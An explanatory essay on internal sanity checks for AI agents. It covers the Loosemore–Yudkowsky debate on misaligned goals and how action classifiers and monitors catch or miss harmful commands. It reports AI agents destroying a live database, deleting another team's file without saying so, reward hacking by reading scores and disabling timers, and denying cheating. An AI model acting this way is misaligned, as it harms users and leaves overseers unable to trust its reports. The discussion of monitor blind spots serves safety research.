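# Sanity Checks Inside AI Systems and What a Checker Would Need to Know

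## What a sanity check is, and what it would mean for an AI to have one

A sanity check is a quick test that a result or plan is not plainly wrong. People run it before they rely on the result, and they accept that it will miss some errors. Engineers, programmers and scientists use the term for tests as different as a back-of-the-envelope estimate and a brief first run of a new program. Some AI systems now send messages, change files and run programs without a person approving each step. One question in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, is whether a check inside such a system could block an action that any sensible person would stop. Another is what the check would need to know to tell a sensible plan from a foolish one.

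Suppose an engineer runs a program that calculates the weight of a steel beam, and it prints minus 340 kilograms. She knows at once that something is wrong, without redoing the calculation or knowing which line of the program is at fault, because she already knew that weights are never negative. Someone who didn't know what weight is would see nothing wrong with minus 340. Her knowledge also limits which errors she can catch. If the program prints plus 340 kilograms, she will spot the error only if she also knows that beams of that size weigh about a tonne.

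Casting out nines is an old check on arithmetic that takes less work than redoing the calculation but misses a measurable share of errors. To check a multiplication, one adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains, multiplies those digits, and reduces the product the same way. The result should match the reduced answer. For 347 × 28, the numbers reduce to 5 and 1, whose product is 5, and the right answer, 9,716, also reduces to 5. The wrong answer 9,726 reduces to 6, so the check catches it. But 9,176, which has two digits swapped, reduces to 5 and passes. The check always misses swapped digits because swapping them doesn't change their sum. If errors are random, it misses about one wrong answer in nine.

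Statisticians use a similar test on published research. If twenty people each answer a question with a whole number, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. The test doesn't require the original data, but it can't show whether a typing error or fraud produced the impossible number.

### From an instruction to an action

Most AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with tools, run on a language model, which is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. When an instruction arrives, software turns the words into numbers and the network transforms them through many layers. The numbers the network computes while processing an input are its activations. They hold its representations, which are patterns that stand for something, such as a quantity, an object or a goal. The last layer produces the next piece of text, which is added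 to the input, and the network runs again to produce the piece after that. Much of this text is written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, which the model produces while working towards an answer. When the model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result to the model as new input.

A model's internal representations affect its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment on one of the AI company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is. Researchers found that the model formed an internal pattern representing Texas before it answered. When they replaced this pattern with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The later step, from a state to its capital, still worked even though the state was wrong.

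Suppose a hospital manager gives an agent access to the records system and tells it to shorten the waiting list. Each waiting patient has a referral record, created when a family doctor sent them to the hospital, and the system displays the length of the list as the number of open records. The agent writes in its reasoning that the waiting list is the number of open referral records, that deleting records lowers this number, and that it should therefore delete them. Its next step is the delete command. If the command runs, the display will show a waiting list of zero, but thousands of people will still be waiting for appointments that nobody will book.

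A check could happen at several points along this route. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) lists an agent's actions, activations and chain of thought as things a monitor can look at. Which of these to check depends partly on what has gone wrong.

### Three faults

Here, a plan counts as sane if it does not rest on a false belief, a bad inference or a wrong goal. A "belief" can be any representation that the system's later steps rely on as fact. Any of these three faults could have led to the plan to delete the records.

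The agent might believe that the open records belong to patients the hospital has already treated, in which case deleting them would be routine cleanup. In July 2026, Antipov (2026) reported a similar mistake in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. The Russian title quotes the agent's admission, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame."

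The agent might instead reason badly from correct facts. It knows that these patients are still waiting and that a patient's record leaves the list when the hospital treats them. From this it wrongly infers the converse, that any patient whose record leaves the list has had treatment.

The remaining possibility is that the agent's facts and reasoning are both correct and its goal is simply to have fewer records. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a well-known example of this fault from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Programmers who want an AI to make people happy train it to recognise smiling faces, and the AI fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. The code runs exactly as written but does something its programmers never intended. Loosemore rejects the scenario, and there is still disagreement about whether a capable AI would notice by itself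 that such a conclusion is absurd.

The agent's words may not be enough to tell which fault it has. If it says "The waiting list is the number of open referral records", it could be stating a mistaken belief about what the manager meant, which it would drop once corrected. It could also be expressing a goal that it would keep pursuing after the correction.

One check rarely catches all three faults. Looking up whether the patients have been treated exposes the false belief, but doesn't help when the agent's information is already correct. Testing each logical step catches the backward inference but misses the other two faults. Loosemore describes "checking code" that would address the wrong goal by comparing the AI's motivation code with what its programmers said they intended, but such code might approve a plan based on an honest mistake about the patients. A flat ban on deleting records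 stops the plan whichever fault produced it, but leaves the fault in place. An agent whose goal is a smaller number can still mark patients as treated or turn new referrals away.

People who oversee AI systems often sort failures differently. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body within the British government, refers to detecting mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. These categories describe what an overseer would see, and each can have more than one cause. An agent may delete records without authority because it wrongly believes it has permission, or because it gives its goal more weight than permission.

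Logicians have two words that separate a false belief from a bad inference. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Take the part of the agent's reasoning that predicts an effect:

- The waiting list is the number of open referral records.
- Deleting the records brings that number to zero.
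- Therefore deleting the records brings the waiting list to zero.

This inference is valid, but it is unsound if "waiting list" means what the manager meant, the people who are waiting. The backward inference about treated patients is invalid, although its premises are true. Neither "valid" nor "sound" applies to the agent's goal until someone writes the goal down as a further premise, for instance that the agent should do whatever makes the list shorter. A checker then has to decide whether that premise is true, and it can't do so by inspecting the records.

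### Who does the checking, and how well

A checker is whatever performs the check, whether a rule, a program, a second model, or the same model asked again. An internal check is part of the AI system and runs without a human. A manager who must approve every deletion is outside the system, and so is a hospital database that refuses deletions from most accounts. A second model that developers build into the agent to review each command is internal, even though it is separate from the model that made the plan. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to have a language model review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

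In the simplest internal check, the software gives the finished plan back to the model that produced it and prompts it to judge whether the plan makes sense. This can catch careless mistakes, but whatever led the model to misread "waiting list" as a count of records may lead it to repeat the error and approve the plan. Suppose that two checkers each miss one bad plan in ten. If their errors are unrelated, only one bad plan in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same plans, one in ten still does. Having a model check its own plan risks this higher failure rate, and so may using a separate model trained on much the same text.

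Another problem with asking a model about its own work is that its account may not describe what it did. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel computations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1. That method is correct, but Claude hadn't used it. This mismatch can do damage on harder problems. Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number when the researchers could find no evidence that it had, and when given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead there. A checker that reads only the model's account may be reading an argument that the model made up to fit its conclusion.

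Two figures describe how well a checker works. The miss rate is the share of bad items it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items it rejects. Casting out nines has a miss rate of about one in nine on random errors and a false alarm rate of zero, provided the clerk does the arithmetic correctly. Checks on plans usually raise some false alarms. Suppose the hospital's agent draws up 10,000 plans in a month and 100 of them are bad. A checker with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 2% stops 90 of the bad plans and lets 10 through. It also stops 198 of the 9,900 good ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false, and the staff may well learn to ignore them.

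Either figure is easy to improve at the expense of the other. A checker that rejects everything never misses. A rule against ever removing a patient from a list would have stopped the hospital agent, but health services have reasons to remove people from lists. Pye (2026) reports in *Stop list GP cleansing until impact is independently reviewed, say doctors* that England's health service has taken nearly 830,000 people off the lists of family doctors' practices since November 2025, as suspected "ghost patients" who may have moved away. These are registration lists, not hospital waiting lists, and the programme is administrative and involves no AI agent. The Doctors' Association UK, a campaign group, supports accurate lists but wants the removals halted until someone has assessed their safety. Whether a removal is appropriate or dangerous depends on whether the patient is still there, and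 the command to remove the entry looks the same in both cases.

Working out either rate requires ground truth, the correct answers against which to score the checker's verdicts. In arithmetic, anyone can redo the sum, but for the hospital's plans someone has to judge which ones were bad, and the score is only as reliable as that judgement. It helps to have a trusted standard, meaning a judge or a set of answers already known to be right. Without one, there is a bootstrapping problem: it is hard to establish that a judge is reliable when the only evidence comes from that judge or from others equally in doubt.

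### Four things to examine in the hospital plan

A checker faced with the hospital agent's plan could examine any of four things, and each requires it to know something different.

- The delete command. Here the checker needs a rule about which commands are dangerous, and it can apply the rule without understanding hospitals. The wording of a command can hide how far it reaches, though. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns a feature of Windows that makes one folder a link to another, so that a command aimed at one place can act on files somewhere else.
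- The predicted result. For this the checker needs a world model, which is whatever a system or checker uses to predict the effects of an action. If the world model covers the database and leaves out the patients, it will predict a waiting list of zero and the plan will look like a success.
- What "waiting list" stands for inside the system, which might be people in need of treatment or rows in a table. The checker has to find the representation among the activations and know what it ought to stand for. In Anthropic's 2025 work, a person needed a few hours to make sense of the traced computation even for a prompt of some tens of words. Narrower readings can be much faster. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from a company that studies the insides of AI models, describes detectors that work in real time. They pick up an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking,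 which is earning the reward for a task without doing what the task was for.
- The argument that led to the command. The checker must be able to test whether each step follows, and it must know enough about hospitals and about the manager's wishes to judge the premises. It also needs the real argument, and the written reasoning may not contain it. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, partly because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

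## Would a capable AI notice by itself that its conclusion is absurd?

If an advanced AI could recognise a foolish plan without help, its designers would hardly need to build in a check. Richard Loosemore thinks that any AI clever enough to fill the galaxy with pictures of smiles would also see that it shouldn't. His critics answer that such an AI could understand exactly why people object and still carry on.

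### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore's main example comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In 2012 Marcus suggested that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with reward. Loosemore calls this AI the Maverick Nanny. Its goal is benevolent, but it forces the drip on people despite their protests. He points out that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet the writers who describe such scenarios call the machine superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human.

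His case against the scenario has four premises:

- A capable AI knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
- Its designers' horror at a plan is strong evidence that the reasoning behind the plan has gone wrong.
- An AI that knows both of these things will doubt the plan, unless its builders made it unable to second-guess its conclusions.
- An AI that could not second-guess its conclusions would never become intelligent enough to be dangerous.

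Loosemore supports the claim about fallibility by listing things that any AI as intelligent as its designers would know about itself. Its abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, its probability estimates contain errors, and when it cuts a search short, the answer can depend on where it stopped.

An AI that knew all this and still went ahead with the drip would have to be following what Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. It reaches a conclusion, meets evidence that the conclusion is unsound, and cannot consider that its own reasoning may be wrong. He thinks that people who tell these stories assume the doctrine without noticing. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, he reminds them that real developers put sanity checks into their systems all the time.

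The last premise rests on the AI's history. A machine that ignores glaring evidence about the drip has presumably ignored glaring evidence before, and Loosemore asks how it could then have learned enough to become superintelligent. If someone did build such a machine, he expects it to notice that acting as if it were infallible contradicts what it knows about itself, and to redesign itself.

### A wrong goal is not a reasoning error

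Few of his critics deny that a capable AI would know it is fallible, but they disagree with him about what the designers' horror is evidence of. Suppose the programmers defined happiness in the AI's code as the amount of dopamine in people's brains. The AI correctly predicts that the drip will raise dopamine more than anything else would. When the programmers protest, it learns that they wanted something different. It can accept this without finding fault in its plan, because the protest gives it no reason to think the drip will fail to raise dopamine.

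One commenter on Loosemore's essay used B001 for benevolence as the code defines it and B002 for what people mean by the word. A superintelligent AI might see that the two differ and that its programmers would prefer B002, but the commenter asked why exactly a machine programmed to maximize B001 would switch. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, had made the same reply to Loosemore in 2013. He added that programmers have to write the goal before the AI is intelligent enough to interpret it, so they can't rely on its later intelligence to tell them what to write.

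The critics' reply depends on the difference between knowing a fact and being motivated by it. An AI knows what its designers want if it can use that information to answer questions and make predictions, and it is motivated by the information if the information changes what it does. Another commenter observed that people show the same gap when they work out what evolution was "directing" them towards and then do something else. For example, a couple who use contraception may know why sexual desire evolved, but they don't conclude that using contraception is a mistake.

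The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to the smiling-faces example in 2006, asking how an AI could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet unable to tell a tiny picture of a smile from a human face. The AI could easily tell them apart, but the part of the system that scores outcomes might give both a high score. Yudkowsky (2011) argued in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* that even a million training pictures would not guarantee that the scoring excludes tiny faces if none of the pictures showed one. If the programmers did manage to exclude them, the AI would fill the galaxy with as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

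Loosemore complained that commenters who invoked B001 were only restating the scenario he had attacked. He offered a simpler case, a superintelligent gardening AI that has to pick some strawberries. Its planning mechanism concludes with certainty that it should use a flamethrower. The AI also predicts that the strawberries will reach the kitchen as smears of charcoal, and it can hear the kitchen staff protesting. He argued that it would surely realise its planning had gone wrong.

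It probably would, but the gardener's case differs from the nanny's. Charcoal fails the gardener's own goal of delivering strawberries, while the drip meets the nanny's goal if that goal is dopamine. If the nanny's goal is happiness in the ordinary sense, and the drip is its clumsy attempt to work out what happiness requires, then the two cases match and Loosemore's argument applies to both. So his second premise holds for false beliefs and bad inferences, but it holds for goals only when the AI's actual goal is already close to the one its designers intended.

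The claim that a stubborn AI could never become capable has a similar problem. An AI that is wrong about how drugs affect the brain will get surprising results and can learn from them, but an AI with the wrong goal gets good results by its own measure, so its experience gives it no reason to change. Bensinger noted that it is easy to reward a machine for becoming cleverer and hard to reward it for choosing better answers to ethical dilemmas. A machine could therefore respond very well to evidence about the world but not to evidence about what it ought to want.

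### Checking code is more code

Loosemore's practical answer is to add his checking code, which would compare the nanny's plan with its programmers' stated intentions. The nanny would have to ask its programmers before connecting anyone to a drip, and they would say no.

Yudkowsky had called this kind of check "an extremely good idea", but he pointed out that programmers can get the check wrong too. If it tells the AI to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, the AI might achieve more satisfaction by rewiring their brains than by improving the code. Loosemore found this bizarre, because an AI that must ask before acting would have to ask the programmers before rewiring them. In his view, Yudkowsky had assumed without saying so that efficiency outranks every other instruction. A designer could easily rank it lower, and then the AI would have no reason to bypass the check.

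In Yudkowsky's version, approval is a quantity to increase, which gives the AI a reason to increase it by any available means, whereas in Loosemore's it is a gate that every plan must pass through. Contributors to the 2011 discussion *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* argued about how well such gates work. One imagined an AI whose goal is as many paperclips as possible, under a rule that it may create only 10,000 a day. It could build giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasts a fraction of a second. Another contributor explained that the AI would look for such loopholes because it optimises for a target. It would discard any plan that misses the target, but would have no reason to discard one merely for getting round a constraint.

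A third contributor thought this too pessimistic and suggested building a check into the calculation. The AI would distrust any plan whose expected value exceeded some threshold, and would ask a human about it before letting the figure influence its actions. This is a sanity check in the everyday sense of suspecting a result that looks too good. It would probably catch the hospital agent's plan to cut the waiting list to zero overnight. But if the agent deleted a few hundred records a week, the predicted improvement might look ordinary enough to pass.

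Loosemore is right that nothing forces an AI to put efficiency first. But his gate works only if the programmers also specify correctly what counts as asking and which actions the AI must ask about. An AI that can choose how to word its question, or which programmer to ask, may get an answer that suits its plan without rewiring anyone. Loosemore replied to arguments like this that the scenarios are supposed to describe designers who did their best, so leaving out an obvious safeguard is unfair. The commenters answered that many safeguards become obvious only in hindsight.

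### What would bring the goal and the knowledge together

One commenter asked what would make an AI with a faulty goal and an accurate model of human wishes compare the two. If the AI read its own code and found an instruction to maximise something labelled "programmersSatisfied", it might not conclude that doing so would leave the programmers unhappy. It might just as easily take the label as information about what satisfies them. To detect the mismatch, some part of the program has to check the goal against the model. The commenter thought code could do this but wanted to know how.

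A commenter more sympathetic to Loosemore suggested that both sides were reasoning sensibly from different, unstated assumptions about the AI's architecture. Yudkowsky's side assumed a separate goal system, which would need an extra component to connect its goals to the machine's knowledge about human happiness. Loosemore assumed a uniform architecture, in which goals and knowledge would stay separate only if a component were added to keep them apart.

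Loosemore calls his preferred design "swarm relaxation". It consists of many small units, each of which keeps adjusting its state to fit the others as well as it can. He calls the links between them weak constraints, because the system can settle into a stable state without satisfying every one. When people look at a scene, he says, a thousand visual clues settle on one interpretation in this way, and a clue that clashes badly with the rest draws attention at once. The AI's motives would work the same way, so no single faulty line of code could define happiness. The whole system would check for sense all the time, rather than in a separate stage.

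When a commenter suggested that such a system might weigh its constraints wrongly and sterilise everyone, Loosemore answered that thousands of constraints would have to fail independently to cause this. This defence is strong if the failures are independent. But if the constraints all come from the same flawed training examples, many could fail together, just as two checkers trained on similar text may approve the same bad plan. The commenter's own objection was that a picture has a correct interpretation to train towards, whereas people disagree about ethics, and that other constraints could outweigh one against harming people.

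Even in a uniform system, the design or training has to determine whether an AI that detects a conflict between its goal and its knowledge then changes the goal, asks a human, or acts on the goal it already has. The architecture can make such conflicts easier to notice, but Loosemore's argument also requires the AI to respond to them as its designers would wish.

### Goals held as guesses

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written ten years before that exchange over checking code, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to design an AI that would respond this way. He started from the reason an ordinary goal-seeking machine resists correction. Suppose the machine has three goals and its programmers want to remove one. It predicts that its future self will work towards all three goals if it keeps them, but only two if it accepts the change. Judged by its current goals, the change is a loss, so it refuses.

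Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the AI treat its goals as uncertain guesses about what its programmers were trying to specify. The AI would then treat the programmers' statements as evidence about whether those guesses are right. In his worked example, the AI considers 100,000 possible worlds, and some action is acceptable in 90,000 of them. The programmer would object by mistake in 9 of those 90,000. If the programmer would also object in 9,000 of the 10,000 worlds where the action is unacceptable, then an objection leaves 9,009 possible worlds, and the action is acceptable in only 9 of them. The AI's confidence in the action drops from 90% to about 0.1%.

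In this machine, the designers' horror counts as much as Loosemore wants it to, because Yudkowsky made the programmers' knowledge part of what the goal means. He warned that this design is easy to fake. A system that merely raises and lowers the strength of its goals when certain events occur, such as a programmer typing "yes", may end up pursuing those events for their own sake, even if the strengths are called "probabilities".

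He illustrated the difficulty with imagined conversations in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. One version of the AI refuses to be corrected because correction would mean fewer copies. A patched version, which values the programmer's satisfaction with its goals, offers to rewire his brain. A better version agrees that its goals should reflect what a sane programmer intended and is happy to revise them, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation because it did not doubt its plan before acting. Only the last version asks first. It reasons that a ten-second delay does little harm if its plan is right, while destroying the Midwest by mistake would do a great deal.

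Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to doubt its design as a whole. If a programmer means to type "i" but types "q", the code doesn't match the programmer's intention. A mistaken theory of how goals should work can cause the same kind of mismatch, and the AI should be willing to correct that too. When its programmers get a "horrible sinking sensation" about what they have built, it should understand that something is deeply wrong. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to adopt this attitude just because it was intelligent. He wrote that having been created by humans would not persuade an arbitrary intelligence to serve human purposes.

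His later essay *Ethical Injunctions* applies the idea to a single conclusion. If the AI ever decides that deceiving its programmers is the right thing to do, it should shut down in a controlled way. The decision counts as a sign of malfunction, however convincing the reasoning. The AI has to adopt the rule while it is still working properly, because a version that had already gone wrong would probably decide against shutting down.

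### What models do when they know better

When Loosemore and his critics were arguing, no AI system could discuss its designers' intentions in any depth. Earlier systems that gamed their instructions, such as the AI that exploited the scoring of a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, had no knowledge of what their tasks were for. Language models do have such knowledge, so researchers can now look for cases where it fails to affect a model's behavior.

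METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how it asked o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned it. The code also disabled the mechanism that would have shown how long the program took. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

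On one task, METR added instructions to the prompt and ran each wording 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose work had real-world consequences. METR cautions that o3 could probably detect that this setting was contrived, and that a model may treat such tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are fair.

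These results count heavily against the idea that understanding is enough. The information that the user would object was available inside o3 but didn't stop it from cheating. It is less clear that o3 considered the user's wishes while planning, since METR asked about them only afterwards, so Loosemore's checking code could still help. Software that put METR's question to o3 before running the program, and blocked the program if the answer was "no", would have stopped this cheat using information already in the model. It would not have stopped every cheat, because on some other tasks o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

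METR's explanation also bears on Loosemore's claim that a machine that ignored inconvenient truths could never become capable. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, and cheating can earn one. Disregarding what users wanted may therefore have helped o3 during training, at least on tasks that a program scored. Cheating was also rare in most settings. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but over 43 times as often on another set, where the model could see all of the scoring code.

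Models from the following year respond more to being told not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under that warning, and four models cheated more when warned. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the computers that ran the test. This shift looks a little like the paperclip-maker's response to its daily limit, though it may only mean that the warning deterred the models from using the most obvious method.

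Asking a model what it thinks of its own behaviour may be getting less informative. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. A model that denies cheating may not recognise what it did as cheating, or it may be hiding it. The denial alone doesn't show which, and finding out may require looking at the model's activations.

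In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, the user wanted more free space in a storage area that several teams shared. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. As with the hospital's waiting list, the number improved in a way that harmed someone else.

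All these models are neural networks that hold their knowledge and motives in the same place, which makes them closer to Loosemore's preferred design than to the compartments his critics imagined. If this were enough to make an AI act on what it knows about people's wishes, we wouldn't expect the models to differ so much. Differences in training are a likelier explanation, though differences in ability may contribute. The low end of the range supports Loosemore on another point, since it suggests that designers who try can make this misbehaviour uncommon in very capable systems. But we can't tell from a rate of 0.8% whether the model rejected a shortcut or never thought of one. None of these tests put a model in the nanny's position either, with a plan already under way and its designers begging it to stop.

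## Checking the action alone

An agent can do damage only by acting, whatever its beliefs or goals, so the simplest check approves or blocks each action before it runs. But a harmful command can be identical to a harmless one, as with the removals from family doctors' lists in England.

### Fixed rules

A fixed rule pairs a pattern with a verdict. The hospital's software could allow every command that only reads records, block every command that deletes one, and ask a person about the rest. Such rules take almost no compute and give the same command the same verdict, whatever else the agent writes. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent Claude Code, recommends a blocking rule to users who want a hard guarantee.

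Many prohibitions can't be expressed as patterns. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code in plain language with the rules the program can enforce. The program's patterns can't enforce an instruction never to save passwords in the shared code, because they don't inspect what a file contains. Other instructions depend on the meaning of an action or the state of the system. People also write rules that are too loose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and that many of these rules in effect let any command run.

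Even a carefully written pattern matches only the text of the command. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command that deletes the leftovers of an earlier build and then rebuilds the program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project folder. In one folder the command deletes only files that the next build will recreate, while in another it deletes the program's source code and history.

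The hospital has the same problem. Suppose two clinics have each entered a referral for the same patient, and the manager asks the agent to remove duplicates. The agent proposes to delete referral 20417. If that is the second copy, the deletion is right, but if it is the only record of someone still waiting, that person loses their place. Checking the database isn't enough either, because deleting the only record is also right when the patient has moved abroad and asked to come off the list. The checker needs to know both what the record is and what the manager asked for.

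*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) applies this principle in 100 office tasks. Each task has two versions, nearly always with the same request, but one fact in the company's records differs, so that the request is permitted in one version and forbidden in the other. A checker that read only the request would judge both versions the same way and get one wrong. The agents tested could look facts up, yet the best of 11 configurations handled both versions correctly in only 59.8% of tasks. In 78.3% of the violations, the agent opened a protected record before establishing that it was allowed to. A hospital checker could face the same difficulty, since finding out whether a patient is still waiting may mean opening a medical file that it has no right to see.

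### A classifier that reads the request

A learned classifier can take the user's request into account. It learns in training how to sort items into classes, here "allow" and "block", whereas a fixed rule relies on a pattern that somebody wrote down. Claude Code, which writes and runs programs on a developer's computer, uses a language model as the classifier in its auto mode. It used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stopped paying close attention. Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, and by late November it was the default for new interactive sessions on every plan.

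Fixed rules still apply first. They let the agent read files without review and edit most files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. Most other actions, including operating system commands and website requests, go to the classifier. Its instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as irreversible destruction and sending private data outside the company, with some exceptions. The instructions also cover how to interpret the user's wishes. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them.

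The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds everything else the agent wrote, including its reasoning, so that the agent's text can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision. The hospital agent might write that all the referrals it is about to delete are duplicates, and a classifier that read this might accept the claim. Using a separate classifier also avoids the risk that a model will judge its own actions leniently.

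Anthropic withholds the results of the agent's commands from its classifier for a different reason. A web page or file may contain planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and these can't mislead a classifier that never reads them. But the classifier then often can't tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job using a number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the number up or made it up.

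Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different information. Adding the agent's messages and the command results made it do worse on a set of harmful actions. Given only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This supports the point about the duplicates that a checker without the request can be cautious but can't tell which deletions someone wanted.

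The classifier works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without writing any reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons in writing before deciding. Anthropic measured both arrangements on three sets of actions: real commands from its employees' work, "overeager" actions in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user would approve, and artificial attempts to send out private data.

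| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 artificial data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release what the first stage stopped, so it can't reduce misses. It releases about 95% of the false alarms, along with roughly one in nine of the overeager actions the first stage caught. Anthropic accepted the extra misses to spare users the interruptions.

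The 17% corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, so that figure is probably an average over repeated runs. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed change to some code, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

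### Rare harm and frequent alarms

The effect of these rates depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful. With both stages running, auto mode would block about 8 of the 10. It would also block 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40, so only about one in six blocked actions would be harmful.

If b is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]. When b is very small, this share depends mostly on f. Halving auto mode's miss rate would raise the share of true alarms from 17% to 19%, while halving its false alarm rate would raise it to 29%. In 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would catch about one more harmful action than the two stages together, but would also raise some 800 more false alarms.

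Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects intrusions into computer networks. In his example, a small site records a million events a day, and 20 of them belong to intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 but also flags one harmless event in a thousand produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only 2% of its alarms are true.

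Auto mode reduces this problem by sending most of its alarms to the agent. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry. This makes a checker usable even when most of its alarms are false, provided that the agent responds to a block by changing its plan.

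The share of harmful actions seems small, though nobody knows exactly what it is. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do limited damage. The checker reviewed the other 720 and blocked 7. Some of those 7 may have been harmless, and some of the actions it approved may have been harmful.

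### Compared with people

A checker that misses 17% of harmful actions may still do better than the person it replaces. In a study Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or refused Claude Code's requests. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused a command that auto mode had allowed in only 6 cases. They also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

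The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own work at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A developer guarding a live database might read more closely. Each tester also saw only one swapped command, chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't show how people and auto mode compare when the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic recommends that people still review important changes to live systems. The result is good evidence that routine approval is a weak safeguard, but it gives less support to the claim that auto mode is as good as an attentive expert.

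### When the request is ambiguous

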